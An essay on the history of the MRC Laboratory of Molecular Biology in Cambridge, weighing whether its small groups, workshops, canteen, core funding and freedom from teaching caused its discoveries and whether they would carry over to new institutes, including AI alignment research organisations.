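# The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology as a model for research institutes

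## The laboratory and the question it raises

The Laboratory of Molecular Biology (LMB) is a research institute in Cambridge, England. The Medical Research Council (MRC), a British public body, funds it and employs its scientists. The LMB grew out of a two-man research unit that the MRC founded in the University of Cambridge's physics department in 1947, and moved into its own building in 1962. According to the laboratory's own *History of the LMB*, its scientists have won twelve Nobel Prizes for research in Cambridge.

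Founders of other institutes have used the LMB as a template. Janelia, the research campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute in Virginia, lists it in *Models of Inspiration* beside Bell Labs and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory. Copying the LMB's arrangements helps only if they caused its success and would have the same effect in the new place, and neither is obvious. Both questions now matter to people setting up organisations for AI alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems, including those more capable than people, act as their developers and users intend.

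### From 1936 to 1979

Max Perutz, a young chemist from Vienna, came to Cambridge in 1936 to join J. D. Bernal's small crystallography group in the Cavendish Laboratory, the university's physics department, and began to study the structure of proteins. Biologists had recently learnt that proteins drive the chemical reactions in living cells, and they believed that genes were made of protein, but nobody knew what a protein looked like or how it worked. Such questions gave rise to molecular biology, the study of how atoms are arranged in proteins and genes, how those arrangements let them do their work, and how a cell copies and reads its genes. X-ray crystallography was the only method that could in principle show the structure of a protein. The crystallographer sends X-rays through a crystal and works out the positions of the atoms from the pattern of scattered rays. W. L. Bragg had founded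 the method on crystals as simple as common salt, whereas a protein has thousands of atoms.

In *The Medical Research Council Laboratory of molecular biology*, Perutz (1997) recalled that the work survived its first decade largely by luck. Bragg took over the Cavendish after Ernest Rutherford's death in 1937 and wanted to see whether his own method would work on biological molecules. When Germany annexed Austria in 1938 and Perutz's money ran out, Bragg got him a grant from the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity. The foundation supported the work until the mid-1960s, but after the war it thought the university should pay Perutz's salary, and the university took nine years to give him a post. John Kendrew, who had joined him in 1945, had money for two years. David Keilin, a biologist who had lent them bench space, suggested that Bragg try the MRC. In October 1947 the council set up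 a unit with Perutz and Kendrew as its founding members.

Francis Crick, Hugh Huxley and James Watson were among the first to join. By 1956 Perutz was looking for bench space in a butterfly museum and an abandoned cyclotron room. The unit then got a prefabricated hut beside the Cavendish, in 1956 according to Perutz and in 1957 according to the caption of *The Hut* in the laboratory's photo archive. Its prospects improved in 1957, when Kendrew produced the first rough structure of a protein and experiments in the United States confirmed Watson and Crick's prediction of how DNA copies itself. Frederick Sanger, who had just worked out the complete sequence of a protein in the university's biochemistry department, agreed to join. Perutz took a plan for a new laboratory to the MRC, which approved it the same day.

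The building opened in 1962, and Perutz described the new laboratory as a merger. His own group, Kendrew's and Crick's came from the Cavendish, Sanger's from biochemistry, and Aaron Klug's from Birkbeck College in London, while Huxley came alone from University College London. The laboratory started with about thirty MRC scientists and roughly as many students, postdoctoral researchers and visitors. It had three divisions: Structural Studies under Kendrew and Perutz, Molecular Genetics under Crick and Sydney Brenner, and Protein and Nucleic Acid Chemistry under Sanger. Perutz persuaded the MRC to make him chairman of a small governing board instead of director, and he kept the post until 1979. By the time the magazine *The Scientist* ran his article *The Art of Planning and Managing a Research Laboratory*, admirers were praising him for how he managed scientists as well as for his science.

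The 1962 building and its canteen cannot have contributed to Watson and Crick's double helix, the first protein structures or the proof that cells read the genetic code in threes, because all of these came earlier. Shared facilities are harder to rule out as a cause, because the unit had used the Cavendish's technical facilities and its own purpose-built X-ray equipment from early on.

### The five features

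People who hold the LMB up as a model usually credit some or all of these:

- Small independent groups, each under a group leader, a scientist who chooses the team's research questions and answers for its results.
- Shared workshops and instruments, with engineers on the staff who build and repair equipment.
- A common canteen, where members of all divisions meet over coffee, lunch and tea.
- Long-term core funding, which is money that the MRC gives the laboratory as a whole for several years and that the laboratory divides itself, in place of grants for single projects.
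- No teaching duties, so that scientists can spend their working time on research.

The sums in the fourth item have become large. The MRC committed almost £170 million in core funding for 2012 to 2017, according to the laboratory's *Fast Facts*.

This list is the conventional one, but researchers who agree that organisation mattered disagree about what belongs on it. Luka Gebel, Chander Velu and Antonio Vidal-Puig studied the LMB's archive and interviewed managers and outside collaborators for a 2024 comment in *Nature*. King's College London's summary of the work, *A management strategy for producing scientific breakthroughs* (2024), also includes small teams that share resources. But the summary leaves out the canteen and freedom from teaching, and it adds five-yearly reviews that can end a project, promotion from within, and tenure without strict publication targets.

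### Features, people or the moment

Gebel and colleagues argue that clear management raised the laboratory's odds of a breakthrough, and that other institutes could do the same. Their evidence comes from the archives of this one very successful laboratory. These are good evidence of what its managers did, but much weaker evidence of what would have happened if they had acted differently.

Perutz leaned towards a different explanation, that the LMB succeeded because of its people. In a preface that Janelia reprints in *Thoughts on Scientific Culture*, he compared the LMB to Renaissance Florence, whose rulers had never organised an interdisciplinary team of painters and sculptors. He wrote that creativity "arises spontaneously from individual talent", though he allowed that a well-run laboratory can foster it and bureaucracy can kill it. If he was right, much of the gap in results between the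 LMB and other institutes is a selection effect, caused by who joined rather than by what the institute did for them. Sanger is the clearest example. He won a Nobel Prize in 1958, four years before he moved into the new building, so the building cannot explain that prize.

Selection does not always dominate in science. In *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment*, Way, Morgan and colleagues (2019) studied 2,453 computer scientists at all 205 departments in the United States and Canada that grant doctorates in the subject. They matched 194 pairs of researchers who had similar training and publication records before one of them got a job at a more prestigious department. That researcher published on average 5.1 more papers than the other in the first five years. Among 359 pairs who worked at similarly prestigious departments but had trained at different ones, the researcher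 with the more prestigious doctorate did not publish significantly more.

That is decent evidence that workplaces matter, with some caveats for the LMB. Hiring committees may spot promise that a publication record misses, as Way and colleagues concede. A count of papers is also a poor measure of rare breakthroughs. More importantly, a scientist's workplace includes the other scientists in it, so each careful hire also shapes everyone else's workplace.

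The features may also have worked by attracting and keeping people. In a passage that Janelia also reprints, John Sulston, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2002 for work at the LMB, doubted that he would have survived a conventional academic career of "juggling teaching, research and administration". If so, the features did contribute to the LMB's success, but in large part through recruitment. That would limit what copying them can achieve, since institutes competing for the same few people cannot all hire them.

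A third explanation is that the laboratory succeeded mostly because of its timing. In the 1940s molecular biology was a new field with large problems that had just become solvable, and few laboratories were equipped to work on them. In *The generation of genius*, the philosopher of biology Michael Ruse (2002) gave weight to talent and to a generous, cooperative atmosphere, but he thought the most important factor was a field "ripe for the picking". He suspected that if any one of the great molecular biologists had gone into philosophy, someone else would have done the work. Watson and Crick knew that rivals in London, or Linus Pauling in California, might beat them to the structure of DNA.

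Ruse's DNA example only partly supports the idea that the LMB succeeded because of its historical moment. Close rivals make it likely that somebody would have found the double helix soon, but they also mean that there was competition, and the groups in London and California had the same opportunity. Protein structure fits the "few competitors" part better. Sulston recalled that it took Perutz twenty-three years to solve haemoglobin and that many chemists and biologists thought he was wasting his time. Few scientists will take on a problem like that, and few funders will pay for it, so long-term funding is also part of the reason the LMB was there when the problem was solved. Timing also doesn't easily explain the laboratory's later success. Its scientists won prizes in 2009, 2017 and 2018, long after the discoveries of the 1950s.

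Someone founding an institute would act differently depending on which of these explanations is right. If the laboratory succeeded mainly because of its arrangements, the founder should copy them. If it succeeded mainly because of its people, the money should go into finding and attracting such people. If it succeeded mainly because of its timing, the founder's main decision is which problem to work on and when.

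### What it means for one feature to be a cause

A feature of the LMB caused part of its success if the laboratory, otherwise unchanged, would have discovered less without it. This test is clear enough when each feature adds a separate amount, but it is harder to apply when features are complementary, meaning they work better together than apart.

Take workshops and long-term funding. Let $Y(w, f)$ be the number of important discoveries that a laboratory makes, where $w$ is 1 if it has workshops and 0 if not, and $f$ is 1 if it has long-term funding and 0 if not. The two features are complementary if

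$$Y(1,1) - Y(0,1) > Y(1,0) - Y(0,0).$$

It is plausible that workshops add more in a laboratory with long-term funding than in one without it, because a new instrument can take years to design and build, and a group with a two-year grant may not be able to wait for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory makes two discoveries with neither feature, three with either one alone, and eight with both. Removing either feature from a laboratory that has both would then mean five fewer discoveries. Yet the two together added only six, so the six can't be divided into a share for each feature. We can still ask how much a feature adds given the others in place. In this example, an institute that copies only the workshops, without the long-term funding, gains one discovery rather than five.

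The best-known evidence for effects of this kind comes from steel. Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi (1997), in *The Effects of Human Resource Management Practices on Productivity*, visited 26 plants that used the same steelmaking process and tracked their work practices and output over time. Plants that adopted a whole system of work teams, flexible jobs, employment security, broad training and incentive pay were substantially more productive than plants with traditional management, while adopting single practices brought no gain. Output on a steel line is far easier to measure than discovery, and the result may not hold for other practices. Ennen and Richter reviewed the empirical studies in leading management and economics journals and found only mixed evidence that individual organisational practices complement one another. They found clearer gains from skilfully matching different kinds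 of resources.

So it would be a mistake to assume that the five features depend on one another. The assumption is also too easy to defend, because if a copy of the LMB disappoints, a defender can always point to some feature it lacked. To be testable, the claim has to specify in advance which features depend on which, and why.

### Why a real cause may not transfer

Even if long-term funding, for example, caused discoveries in Cambridge, it might not do so elsewhere. The claim that a feature transfers, meaning that it would have the same effect in a new setting, needs its own evidence.

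Education policy researchers have thought about this more than most, partly because of an expensive mistake. California cut class sizes because a randomised trial in Tennessee had found that smaller classes raised achievement, but the policy failed. CfEY's *Causation in Evidence-Based Policymaking and Education* (2021) traces the failure to the inference "It worked there, so it'll work here". Smaller classes need more teachers and rooms, and a whole state needs far more of them than a trial does.

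Joyce and Cartwright, in *Bridging the Gap Between Research and Practice*, separate three claims that people often confuse: "It worked", "It works" and "It will work here". A good trial supports the first. Someone who wants to make the third needs to know whether the local setting allows the steps by which the cause produces its effect, which support factors the cause needs, and what might prevent the effect. Educational software, for example, needs pupils who can use a computer. Joyce and Cartwright think that education has few useful general claims that hold almost everywhere, as the claim that aspirin relieves headaches does, so this local knowledge is usually necessary. Research management seems unlikely to have many more such claims.

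For the LMB, this means asking how each feature worked before deciding whether to copy it. If the workshops mattered because nobody sold good enough X-ray tubes, they will matter less in a field where researchers can buy or rent what they need. If long-term funding mattered because the structure of haemoglobin took twenty-three years to solve, its value to a new institute depends on how many years that institute has.

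### Why alignment researchers look for models

Alignment research ranges from mathematical work on what would guarantee safe behaviour to experiments on existing AI systems. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, do much of this research, but some also want it done elsewhere. OpenAI argues in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and beneficial. It is giving $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research that the UK AI Security Institute created.

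People in the field look for institutional models because they are building institutions quickly, with a lot of money and little precedent. In June 2026, Jack Clark's *Import AI 461* reported the launch of Sequent, a non-profit since renamed Resolution. Its founders come from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, an alignment theory group. Resolution plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, close to the size of the LMB when it opened. Resolution has since received a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, $52 million of it conditional on hiring and computing needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution's staff expect much more philanthropic money to reach the field and describe the challenge as "how to turn additional capital into safety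 progress".

Perutz would have recognised some of their answers. They want talented researchers who work in the same building and talk regularly, and a handful of research directors with substantial autonomy over direction and hiring. They base this largely on their own experience of working together, so their choices are not evidence that the LMB's arrangements transfer. The setting also differs in ways that could matter a great deal. Perutz left the locks off the doors during construction, both to save money and to symbolise the absence of secrets. Resolution expects it may need good security before AI companies will give it access to their most advanced models, and it thinks superintelligence may arrive within a few years.

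## How Perutz and his colleagues explained their success

Perutz opened his article for *The Scientist* with a 1959 visit by a Soviet delegation, which came to Cambridge to learn how he had planned his research unit. The visitors imagined that he had picked his team as Noah picked animals for the ark, two from each discipline. In his longer essay on the laboratory, Perutz added that they were disappointed to hear that the unit "had grown haphazardly" and that he left people to do whatever interested them.

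The laboratory's early growth was partly improvised. *Max Perutz (1914-2002)*, a 2002 notice from the International Union of Crystallography, puts the group at four people in 1950 and about 40 in 1960, and Perutz housed them wherever he could find a room. But he planned the 1962 building carefully, down to where his own office door opened. The improvisation and the planning are consistent if he planned the working conditions and left the research questions to the researchers, which is roughly how he described his job.

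Recruitment seems to have been partly planned to fill gaps in expertise. Perutz recalled that in 1956 the unit was still too weak in biochemistry to count as interdisciplinary, and he called Sanger's agreement to join the most important of the events that changed its prospects.

### Small groups and a free hand

Perutz thought that the people in charge of a laboratory should keep doing research. He wrote that seeing the chairman at the bench or the X-ray tube, instead of behind a desk, set a good example and raised morale. *A unique venue of discoveries in structural chemistry and structural biology* (Hargittai and Hargittai, 2021) includes the recollections of Sidney Altman, who was a postdoc at the LMB from 1969 to 1971 and later won a Nobel Prize for work on RNA. He told Hargittai and Hargittai that about a dozen "absolutely amazing scientists" set the tone and worked in the laboratory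 every day alongside everybody else.

Not every leader did much experimental work. Klug did little himself, according to *Liebe's summary of Aaron's life*, part of a biography of him. The experimentalist John Finch collaborated closely with him for forty years, and Klug scrutinised all the new data. Judson wrote in *Going Strong at 75* that Crick did science largely by talking. So the leaders all spent their days on science, whether or not they did experiments themselves.

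They also gave young scientists a good deal of freedom. Perutz wrote that the governing board never directed research but tried to attract or keep talented young people, and that his own part was to take an interest in their work and make sure they had the means to do it. Watson wrote in *A calm, kind man who revelled in his team's success* that he knew nothing about crystallographic methods when he briefly lost his American fellowship in the early years, but Perutz told him he would find the money to keep him. Perutz also stood by Crick after Crick fell out with Bragg in October 1951.

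Brenner used the same freedom to change fields. In 1963 he wrote to Perutz that he wanted to extend his research from bacteria and their viruses to multicellular animals. By 1965 he had settled on a small worm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, according to *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of data sharing in genome research. He shared a Nobel Prize in 2002 for his work on the worm.

In *The unique research environment in the Cambridge labs*, a talk recorded in 1994, Brenner explained why he thought this freedom worked. His group had many postdocs, largely from the United States, and each ran part of a project alone. This taught them how to do science. It also helped morale, because nobody else in the world was working on the same thing. If a hundred laboratories with forty people each are pursuing the same result, a newcomer faces odds of 4,000 to one and does nothing. The benefit to morale depended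 on timing as well as organisation, because a group leader can hand out projects without rivals only in a field that is still fairly empty.

The freedom had limits, especially for students. Suzanne Cory, an Australian who came as a doctoral student in the 1960s and later directed a research institute in Melbourne, recalled her start in *Joan Heath interviews Suzanne Cory and Joan Steitz* (Heath, Cory and Steitz, 2022). Crick and Brenner chose her project, which needed a technique she had never used, and Brenner asked whether she was up to it. She later persuaded her supervisor to let her change methods. The crystallographer David Blow wrote in his obituary of Perutz, *Max Ferdinand Perutz 1914–2002* (2002), that the staff felt they chose their own direction, but that the long-term goals came from Perutz.

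Small groups now come first in most lists of what made the LMB work, but Perutz's essay does not argue for them as such. Hugh Pelham, the deputy director in 2002, argued for them in Connor's *Inside the Nobel Prize factory* (2002), saying that members of a large group tend to think along one line and overlook the alternatives.

### Workshops, stores and shared instruments

Perutz was most specific about equipment. Soon after the MRC founded the unit, he and Kendrew asked the MRC for money to appoint an engineer, D. A. G. Broad, who designed an X-ray tube with a rotating anode. Electrons strike the metal anode, which gives off X-rays and a lot of heat. Rotating it spreads the heat over more metal, so the tube can run at higher power. Broad's tube produced a beam ten times stronger than that of commercial tubes, so a crystallographer could record the same pattern in roughly a tenth of the time.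 The Rockefeller Foundation also bought the unit specialised cameras in America. Perutz thought that no other group in the field had such good equipment, and that this equipment made the first protein structures possible.

He drew a general lesson from this. The new laboratory got large mechanical and electronic workshops, "as if it were a physics lab", so that its scientists could develop instruments that nobody sold. It also got:

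- a photographic workshop;
- stores with all the routine chemicals and supplies, so that nobody had to wait for a delivery;
- a service engineer, so that a broken instrument did not have to wait for the manufacturer's repairman.

Perutz believed that people could get on with their work faster at the laboratory than anywhere else he knew. Blow thought open access to the workshops also helped, because researchers passed their enthusiasm directly to the technical staff.

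Members of the laboratory also shared the scientific instruments. Perutz justified this rule by saying that it saved money and forced people to talk to each other.

The story of the X-ray tube is probably the best evidence of a cause in any of these recollections, because Perutz named the device, its advantage over what others could buy, and the result that depended on it. But the work needed a new idea as well as good equipment. By Blow's account, Perutz and Kendrew were stuck because their X-ray methods, though good for small molecules, seemed hopeless for anything as large as a protein. Perutz solved this in 1953 by attaching mercury, a heavy atom, to haemoglobin and comparing the X-ray pattern with that of ordinary haemoglobin. The spots fell in the same places with slightly different intensities. These small differences, which good instruments help to measure, gave him the information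 he had lacked.

Workshops also mattered less for some kinds of research than for others. Watson and Crick needed metal models, and Hargittai and Hargittai note that helpers at the Cavendish made excellent ones. Sanger's protein sequencing depended more on chemistry. He credited his main breakthrough to partition chromatography, a way of separating similar molecules that A. J. P. Martin and R. L. M. Synge had invented in Leeds. Both cases predate the 1962 workshops and so are not evidence about them, but they suggest that a workshop's value depends heavily on whether the research needs apparatus that nobody sells.

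### Getting people to talk

Experience had taught Perutz that laboratories often fail because their scientists never talk to each other. He relied mainly on the canteen to prevent this. His wife, Gisela Perutz, managed it for more than twenty years and made sure that the food was good and that people made friends there. Blow called the tea room the laboratory's most characteristic feature and wrote that most people went three times a day. To encourage conversation, Perutz also had his office door open straight into the corridor, because at the Cavendish most people could reach the professor only through his secretary's office. A foreign visitor once walked in and offered to give Perutz a lecture, then gave it even though Perutz had said, "No, thank you, not just now."

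Crick added a yearly week of seminars called Crick Week. Perutz observed that in most laboratories, only the speaker's own group attends a seminar. Everyone was supposed to attend Crick Week, so that they knew about all the work in the building. Crick dominated the seminars with searching questions and sharp comments.

Some people who were junior at the time remembered the talk as useful and sometimes rough. Altman said that the senior scientists sat with everybody else at tea, took ideas seriously from the youngest student or technician, and were "honest and very forthright in their criticism". In *From MRC-Cambridge to Madison, Wisconsin* (2013), Dove and Shedlovsky, who were postdocs in the early 1960s, recalled daily debates between people who studied the structure of molecules and people who studied what genes do. As an example of an idea that moved between people in this way, they described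 how Roger Freedman, a doctoral student of Brenner's, and his colleague Simon Pickvance realised that a certain kind of light microscope could be used to follow dividing cells inside a living worm. Sulston, Robert Horvitz and others then did the hard work.

People also talked in shared offices, which may have mattered more than the canteen. In the early 1950s Perutz got Bragg to give Watson and Crick a room of their own. Watson explained that this let Perutz and Kendrew do their experiments next door without having to listen to Crick's boisterous voice. Brenner later shared an office and a blackboard with Crick for years. In the notes of an interview by Macfarlane (2007), *Sydney Brenner interviewed by Alan Macfarlane 23rd August 2007*, Brenner recalled that their conversations produced ideas, which he then tested in the laboratory.

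Brenner also gave some of the credit to the Cambridge colleges. He told Dzeng in *How academia and publishing are destroying scientific innovation* (2014) that in most places scientists socialize within the laboratory, whereas in a college they meet people from other sciences and from outside science. Dove and Shedlovsky listed other reasons, including the Cricks' wild parties and Saturday mornings in the laboratory kitchen, where Brenner free-associated over coffee about life and experiments.

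Dove and Shedlovsky thought the canteen depended on an English custom of stopping for morning coffee and afternoon tea. Americans who had seen how well it worked tried more than once to introduce the habit at home, but as far as the couple knew, it never caught on there. If Dove and Shedlovsky are right, the English tea break was a support factor in Joyce and Cartwright's sense, and a founder elsewhere could build a canteen and still find that people ate at their desks.

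### A chairman and no director

Perutz wanted to be chairman rather than director because he and the other leaders did not differ in age or distinction. The first board consisted of Crick, Kendrew, Sanger and Perutz. A 1967 photograph in the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *Max Perutz (1914 – 2002)* shows six members, with Huxley and Brenner added. The board alone made major decisions on scientific policy, and it met only when there was one to make. Perutz carried out its decisions and answered to the MRC for the money. He thought this arrangement worked smoothly and left him free for his own research.

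The title of chairman had another advantage. The MRC strictly barred directors from continuing to work in the same laboratory after they reached retirement age. When Perutz reached it, he announced that he had never been the director, only the chairman, and carried on with his research. According to Blow, the staff warmly welcomed this.

In a 2012 commentary in *Nature*, which Physics Today's *In praise of egalitarianism* (2013) summarises, the historian William Bynum asked what had made several laboratories great, including those of the chemist Justus von Liebig and the physiologist Ivan Pavlov. He found one factor, egalitarianism, particularly strong at the LMB, where it extended from individual groups to the whole institution. He noted that Perutz kept bureaucracy to a minimum and that the laboratory had a single administrator, Audrey Martin, until 1973. The suggested explanation is that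 ideas and collaborations form more easily when rank does not get in the way and young researchers have an equal chance at resources.

Bynum's comparison can show that great laboratories share some traits, but showing that egalitarianism makes a laboratory great would also require examining egalitarian laboratories that achieved little. Physics Today sensibly added that loose management would be a poor way to build a massive neutrino detector or a space probe, which need firm structures to keep hundreds of tasks on course.

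The laboratory was also not entirely equal. It had heads of division, and Kendrew was deputy director until 1974, although there was no director. Perutz mentioned the post in *John Kendrew* without commenting on this oddity. Altman called the senior scientists "gods". He recalled that when a glass tube in his experiment broke and scattered radioactive material over his work space, he went to Brenner, who was busy and sent him away. When Sanger heard about it, he put on rubber gloves and began to clean the floor with a sponge. Klug was usually generous, but according to his biography he could berate people in public for what he saw as stupidity, and he grew angry when he thought someone was trying to steal his results.

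Women had more serious reason to complain. Joan Steitz, an American biochemist, came to the LMB as a postdoc in the late 1960s because the laboratory very much wanted her husband, a crystallographer. It had no clear plan for her, and Crick suggested a literature project in the library, but she preferred experiments. She talked to people in the laboratory until she found a project that nobody wanted because it was so hard. After about a year of failure with one method, she switched to another and sequenced a piece of messenger RNA, which brought her offers of faculty jobs. Cory could not remember any woman scientist in an official senior post, and she thought the strong women scientists there did not get the recognition or status they deserved. Steitz added that some of the women crystallographers got more recognition later, but the molecular biologists less so.

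Steitz's story is evidence both for and against giving researchers a free hand. People talked to her readily enough that she could find an abandoned problem, and nobody stopped a determined postdoc from taking it up. But she started from the library because a famous man had made a guess about her. A laboratory that relies on its leaders' eye for talent, with few formal procedures, will miss people whose talent those leaders don't recognize. Cory and Steitz overcame this, but we don't know how many others did not.

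Cory said the young scientists gave one another confidence and "stiff competition". Dove, who had worked with Linus Pauling in California, sensed that any connection with this great rival caused tension in the canteen.

### Money with few questions

Perutz gave much of the credit for the LMB's success to the MRC, and above all to Harold Himsworth, its secretary from 1949 to 1968. Himsworth supported the unit through many years when it had little to show and only the faintest hope of ever benefiting medicine. Perutz reported directly to him rather than to a committee. Himsworth negotiated the council's annual grant directly with the Treasury and could make decisions within the council's broad policy, so a single well-informed person could approve what Perutz needed. Himsworth's staff also spared the laboratory paperwork and saw helping with the research as their main responsibility.

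The scientists believed this mattered mainly because it gave them time. Perutz named three later structures that he thought nobody at the laboratory could have solved on short-term grants: Nigel Unwin's of the acetylcholine receptor, Richard Henderson's of bacteriorhodopsin and John Walker's of an enzyme that makes the cell's energy carrier, ATP. In the passage that Janelia reprints, Sulston recalled that nobody had to justify everything in advance. He said the council gave researchers time, but only "a limited amount of space and resources".

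Brenner told Dzeng that the old LMB never let a visiting committee assess individuals, only the work of a group as a whole, because a committee that looked at individuals would call someone unproductive for not having published anything in five years. His example was Sanger, who by Brenner's reckoning published little of importance between his work on insulin in 1952 and his first paper on RNA sequencing in 1967, and then had another long gap before DNA sequencing in 1977. Brenner thought a modern committee would have cut off Sanger's support.

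The practice makes sense, but Sanger is a slightly odd example of it. He won a Nobel Prize in 1958, in the middle of the earlier gap, and few committees would have dared to close down a recent laureate's work. Perutz himself is a better example, because he began work on haemoglobin in 1937 and was still stuck in the early 1950s, when he had not yet won a Nobel Prize.

The laboratory had long-term funding, but new arrivals did not necessarily have long-term jobs. Brenner, who had three children, joined the unit at the end of 1956 on a three-year post at £1,100 a year. The MRC was not the only funder, and Perutz also called the Rockefeller Foundation's grant crucial to the unit's success. The Foundation could buy foreign cameras, which may have made it a useful supplement to a government council.

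Perutz was also convinced that paperwork does harm. He complained that under Margaret Thatcher's governments bureaucracy had multiplied in the name of accountability, leaving directors less time for the science that had earned them their posts. But he then wrote that none of this had "so far affected the amazing productivity" of the LMB. That is hard to reconcile with his explanation, because if light administration had been a major cause of the laboratory's success, more than a decade of heavier administration should have done some visible damage. He could reply that protein structures take many years, so the damage would come late, or that the LMB's own managers did most of the extra work. Both are possible, but his essay offers no evidence for either.

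### Who taught, and whom

The LMB's scientists worked for the MRC, not the university, so they did not have to teach undergraduates. Sanger valued this highly. In a 1988 article, part of which Janelia reprints, he wrote that he had tried to avoid both teaching and administration, partly because he thought he would be no good at them and partly out of selfishness, since he enjoyed research far more. Experiments were his main occupation from his doctorate until he retired.

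Staying out of teaching put Sanger's group at a disadvantage while it was in a university department. Sanger told his biographer, in *Interview of Fred by the author in 1992* (2014), that his group in biochemistry had nothing to do with the teaching, "so we were the poor relations". Both his group and Perutz's were looking for new laboratories and room to expand, which a separate institute provided.

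But some of the leaders chose to teach undergraduates. Kendrew was director of studies in science at Peterhouse, a small Cambridge college, and in 1962 he recruited Klug as a teaching fellow. In Web of Stories' *Teaching at Peterhouse College, Cambridge*, recorded in 2005, Klug recalled that he received £300 a year, seven meals a week and parking. He taught small groups for six hours a week, usually in two three-hour stretches, and continued for a few years after winning the Nobel Prize in 1982. When he took over from Kendrew as director of studies, he brought in colleagues from the LMB, including Finch for mathematics and Jo Butler for biochemistry. Perutz encouraged him because so few people in the laboratory had direct links to the university.

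Klug thought teaching was worthwhile, partly because it helped his research, though he knew that some of his colleagues considered it a waste of time. He had to teach optics, and he believed that this influenced him when he began to analyse electron microscope pictures of regular structures by optical diffraction, which was close to the work for which he won his prize. Teaching spectroscopy later helped him understand nuclear magnetic resonance when he wanted to bring the technique to the LMB. Teaching also put the laboratory in contact with good students, some of whom came to work there. Klug admitted that he could manage it all only because able students, postdocs and colleagues kept his research going while he was away.

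The LMB let its scientists choose whether to teach undergraduates, so a founder who forbids teaching would not be following Perutz's example. Sanger and Klug had opposite teaching habits, and both won Nobel Prizes for work there, which suggests that letting people choose may matter more than the number of hours they save.

Training research students and postdocs was part of the laboratory's research, since they did much of the experimental work. Crick was still a doctoral student when he and Watson worked out the structure of DNA. Brenner thought two circumstances outside the laboratory's control helped. Cambridge let people take doctorates in subjects they had not studied as undergraduates, which suited physicists who wanted to move into biology. And from the late 1950s an "enormous stream" of talented American postdocs came to the laboratory, many of whom went home to lead molecular biology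 in the United States.

### How far to trust these recollections

The recollections are good evidence of how people worked. Perutz had an interest in praising his own arrangements, but Altman, Dove and Shedlovsky, who were junior to him, remembered much the same tea breaks and open arguments. Cory and Steitz had real grievances, but Cory still said that Cambridge had an incredible influence on her.

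The agreement about causes is less impressive, because many later writers took their explanation from Perutz rather than reaching it independently. Perutz first published his four-page essay in the journal *Molecular Medicine* in November 1996. Blow quoted it in his obituary to explain the laboratory's achievements. Connor quoted the essay's sentence about scientists who never talk and retold the stories of the canteen, the shared equipment and the missing locks.

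Perutz also made the history sound easier than it was. He remembered that the MRC approved his plan for a new laboratory on the day he presented it. *Francis Crick, cross-worlds influencer* (Aicardi, 2016), which draws on the historian Soraya de Chadarevian, describes the same project as a long and difficult negotiation between the unit, the university and the council that lasted from 1953 until the move in 1962. The university resisted the researchers' plans and offered little cooperation because it did not know what to do with a group that belonged to no single discipline. The council may well have approved the plan in a day, but a founder who has read only Perutz will probably underestimate how much negotiation lies ahead.

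Brenner's memories need a different sort of caution. He compared the early molecular biologists to an evangelical sect whom everyone else thought slightly mad. Aicardi points out that scientists' memoirs are full of misunderstood geniuses at odds with the establishment, though she finds this picture partly accurate here, since most geneticists had little interest in molecular genetics even in the late 1950s. Brenner's opinions also changed with the occasion. In 2007 he likened science to a medieval guild with very good journeymen and apprentices, but in 2014, while attacking how American laboratories treat their students, he urged young people not to accept apprenticeship.

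People inside a laboratory are also poorly placed to notice causes that affect everyone around them. De Chadarevian's *Designs for Life* traces how the growth of molecular biology was an integral part of Britain's postwar reconstruction, according to *Deep Reads*, a survey of histories of the field. Perutz says little about this in his essay and attributes the money to Himsworth's foresight and courage. Brenner did acknowledge this kind of luck, advising students to get born at the right time and in the right place, and to have some talent as well.

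A larger problem is that nearly everyone who left an account did well. A scientist who spent ten years at the LMB failing to solve a problem, despite complete freedom and an excellent workshop, had much less reason to write about it, and interviewers had less reason to call. The recollections therefore include many cases in which patience led to success and almost none in which it didn't, so we can't tell from them how often the MRC's gamble succeeded.

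None of these people saw the laboratory run without its canteen or workshops, so their claims about what would have happened are informed guesses. Sanger's career offers slightly better evidence. He did the work for his first Nobel Prize in the university's biochemistry department and the work for his second at the LMB. He avoided teaching and had long stretches at the bench in both places, but only the LMB had Perutz's canteen and neighbours from other fields. Uninterrupted time therefore seems to have mattered more to him than conversation in the canteen, though one career is weak evidence, and Sanger was by his own account "not much good at the talking".

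## How the main discoveries were made

Dates provide a partial check on what these people remembered, because a feature of the laboratory could have caused a discovery only if it was there first. The case is stronger if somebody recorded a specific use for the feature, as Perutz did for Broad's X-ray tube. Dates can't show which of several features mattered when all of them were already in place, as they were for most of the discoveries after 1962.

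### Haemoglobin and myoglobin, 1937 to 1959

Haemoglobin carries oxygen in the blood, and myoglobin, a related protein a quarter of its size, stores oxygen in muscle. By 1959 Perutz and Kendrew had worked out the three-dimensional structures of both, the first anyone had determined for a protein.

A crystallographer gets from an X-ray pattern to a picture by adding up waves, one for each spot in the pattern. Strandberg, Dickerson and Rossmann (2009), in *50 Years of Protein Structure Analysis*, give the formula for the density of electrons $\rho$ at a point in the crystal:

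$$\rho(x,y,z)=\frac{1}{V}\sum_{h,k,l}|F_{hkl}|\,e^{i\alpha_{hkl}}\,e^{-2\pi i(hx+ky+lz)}$$

Here $V$ is the volume of the crystal's repeating unit, and $h$, $k$ and $l$ are whole numbers that label the spot. The photograph gives $|F|$, the strength of each wave, but not $\alpha$, the phase, which fixes where the wave's peaks fall. Without the phases, the molecule's structure cannot be calculated. Perutz began photographing haemoglobin crystals in 1937 and did not find a way to get the phases until 1953.

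Perutz had little to show a funder during those sixteen years. *Optimism, Persistence, and Our Collective Crystal Ball* (Wellems, 2010) quotes a 1948 paper in which he called the task about as promising as "a journey to the moon". His model of haemoglobin was then wrong. Chemistry World reports that he had no students because Cambridge dons advised graduates to stay away. When Bragg asked the MRC for money in 1947, its secretary, Edward Mellanby, accepted the risk, although Bragg told him that the chance of success was remote and that any medical use was probably a long way off.

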